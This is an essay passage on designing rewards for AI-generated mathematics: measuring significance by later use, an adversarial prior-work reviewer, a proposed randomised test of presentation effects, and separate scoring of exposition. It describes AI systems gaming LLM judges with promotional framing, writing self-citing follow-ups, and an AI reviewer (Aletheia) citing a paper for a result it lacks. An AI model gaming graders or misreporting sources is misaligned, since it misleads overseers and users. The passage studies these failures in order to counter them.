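Bloom writes that the importance of a solution "may take years or decades to become evident". A developer could wait and count how often other mathematicians use the theorem. In a formal library such as Mathlib, software can trace which earlier theorems each proof depends on. Counting these dependencies would leave out citations added only to make a paper sound well connected.

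Counting the later proofs that use a theorem would still overrate some trivial facts, such as the fact that adding zero changes nothing, which a huge number of proofs use. A better measure would estimate how much work the theorem saved, for instance by removing it and seeing how much longer the later proofs become. If an argument uses the "parity rigidity principle" (the sum of two odd numbers is even) in 50 places, replacing it adds one line, whereas replacing a deep theorem might add 100 pages.

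Presentation can influence later use indirectly, because mathematicians are more likely to use theorems they have read about. A system could also write follow-up papers that use its own theorem, so a count of later uses should include only work by independent people.

Later use takes too long to appear to be a practical direct reward, but developers could train a judge on old theorems whose later use is already known. Tong and colleagues trained a similar judge using citations, but it read titles and abstracts. A judge that saw only bare theorem statements couldn't learn to favour promotional language. It would have to be tested on theorems too recent for the underlying model's training data to show which became important.

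### A reviewer who searches for prior work

A developer can also reward a second system for arguing against the first system's claims. Given a new theorem, the second system would look for an earlier paper that contains it, or a known theorem that implies it in a few lines. It would also check any claim that the field has made no progress for a decade.

The Erdős problems show how much such a search can change. The Google DeepMind team's January account listed 5 of Aletheia's 13 meaningful solutions as apparently new. By March, Feng and colleagues counted only 4, and they describe such labels as an upper bound on novelty. One problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers another, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked it. A search for the problem's name would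 miss that remark, so the reviewer has to recognise the mathematics.

AI reviewers can invent evidence too. Aletheia once cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. If a judge rewarded the reviewer for sounding convincing, the reviewer might learn to exaggerate how similar a new theorem is to an old one. The reviewer should earn credit only when a person confirms the match, or when Lean accepts a short proof of the new theorem from the old one.

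Searching prior work shows only how new the theorem is. The product of two particular 40-digit numbers may never have been published, so it would count as new, but it would not be significant.

### A randomised test of presentation

None of these methods measures how much presentation affects the ratings that people and models give now. A randomised experiment could measure this by presenting the same theorems in different ways and asking readers how significant they are, but no published experiment appears to have done so.

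The closest evidence comes from studies of LLM judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that when judges compared two answers with the same content, source labels and other citation-like details could change which one they preferred. Length didn't explain the whole effect. In one group of pairs, the worse answer had citations, and GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5 percent of the time. Telling the judge to ignore citations reduced this to zero.

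*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that option labels and stated authorship moved models' scores by at most 1.57 percentage points, much less than cues about quality or changes to the rubric's wording. The paper studied general text, but promotional language is much like a cue about quality.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared judges' scores for university-level proofs with how densely the proofs used mathematical typesetting. The correlation was about 0.17 for one judge and 0.16 for another, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no clear correlation. These correlations are small, and the scores measure correctness rather than significance.

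An experiment on significance could use 60 theorems with checked proofs, chosen to range from trivial to important. Writers would prepare six versions of an abstract for each:

- a plain version
- four versions that each add one tactic: promotional language, an unearned link, a suggestive name or selective generality
- a version with all four

Specialists who aren't raters would confirm that every sentence is true and that the additions contribute no mathematics. For selective generality, they would confirm that the broader statement has the same proof as the narrower one and covers no new cases that anyone wanted.

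Each reader would see a given theorem only once, in a randomly chosen version, and rate its significance from 0 to 100. The same mathematicians could serve as specialists and non-specialists, so the comparison wouldn't depend on recruiting two separate groups. For example, a number theorist would be a specialist for theorems about primes but not for theorems about knots. LLM judges would rate the same abstracts.

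For each tactic, the presentation effect is the average rating of the versions that use it minus the average rating of the plain versions. Here is an invented example in which non-specialists rate abstracts for eight theorems, with and without an unearned link.

| Theorem | Plain | With the link | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 48 | +7 |
| B | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| C | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| D | 62 | 61 | −1 |
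| E | 48 | 57 | +9 |
| F | 35 | 42 | +7 |
| G | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| H | 52 | 58 | +6 |
| Average | 49.1 | 54.1 | +5.0 |

The estimated effect is 5 points. To see whether chance could explain it, suppose the link has no effect, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose the signs, 10 (about 4 percent) give an average at least 5 points from zero, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026), a study of language models' mathematics, uses the same sign-flipping test and treats each item as a single observation, because several ratings of one item aren't independent.

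If specialists in the same hypothetical experiment showed an effect of 1 point, expertise would have removed most of the effect. The version combining all four tactics would show whether their effects add up. If they do, four effects of 5 points would raise ratings by 20 points. If so much praise made readers suspicious, ratings might rise by less or even fall.

The full experiment would need 3,600 specialist ratings, with 10 for each of six versions of 60 theorems. That could mean 360 mathematicians rating ten theorems each in their own field. If ratings of the same abstract have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two versions of one theorem has a standard error of $15\sqrt{2/10} \approx 6.7$ points. Averaging over 60 theorems reduces this to about 0.87, so a 95 percent interval would extend about 1.7 points either side of the estimate, or somewhat more if the effect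 varies between theorems. A smaller study could test only the unearned link, with 1,200 ratings.

The test should also include abstracts that a system has optimised, since these may have a much larger effect than an ordinary writer's. The researchers could have a model write many true abstracts for each theorem, keep the one an LLM judge rates highest, and show it to mathematicians as a seventh version. If the judge's rating rises by 20 points and the specialists' by 1, the system has learned to exploit the judge, and specialists would mostly notice. If both rise by 20, using specialists as raters won't solve the problem.

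### Scoring the exposition separately

Thurston and Bessis would object that these methods remove some things worth keeping. An introduction can help people understand a theorem, and a reward based on bare statements gives a system no reason to write a good introduction. But a developer can reward good exposition without letting it raise the significance score.

Scores for significance and presentation should not be averaged into one mark. *COMPOSE* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score generated theorems on mathematical content, technical depth, novelty, precision and specificity, and reports each score and their average. With scores out of 10, for example, a weak theorem in a careful write-up might get 5, 3, 2, 9 and 9, and a strong theorem in a vague one might get 7, 7, 7, 3 and 4. Both average 5.6. Training on the average would reward them equally, even though the first needs better mathematics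 and the second only needs rewriting.

A developer could instead set the significance score from the theorem's statement alone, before anyone writes the introduction. The write-up would then earn a separate reward based on how well graduate students answer questions after reading it, such as whether the theorem applies to a new example, which step fails without a certain hypothesis, and whether the result brings a proof of Goldbach's conjecture any closer. If 80 percent of readers answer the last question correctly after reading a plain version, but only 50 percent do after reading a version that adds an unearned link to the conjecture, the link has lowered the write-up's score.

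Such a test would reward clear explanations and honest disclaimers, which a ban on self-assessment might remove. Crediting a new concept properly would be harder, because students might find the definition difficult at first and its value could lie in theorems that nobody has thought of yet. The author would have to wait for other mathematicians to use the concept.
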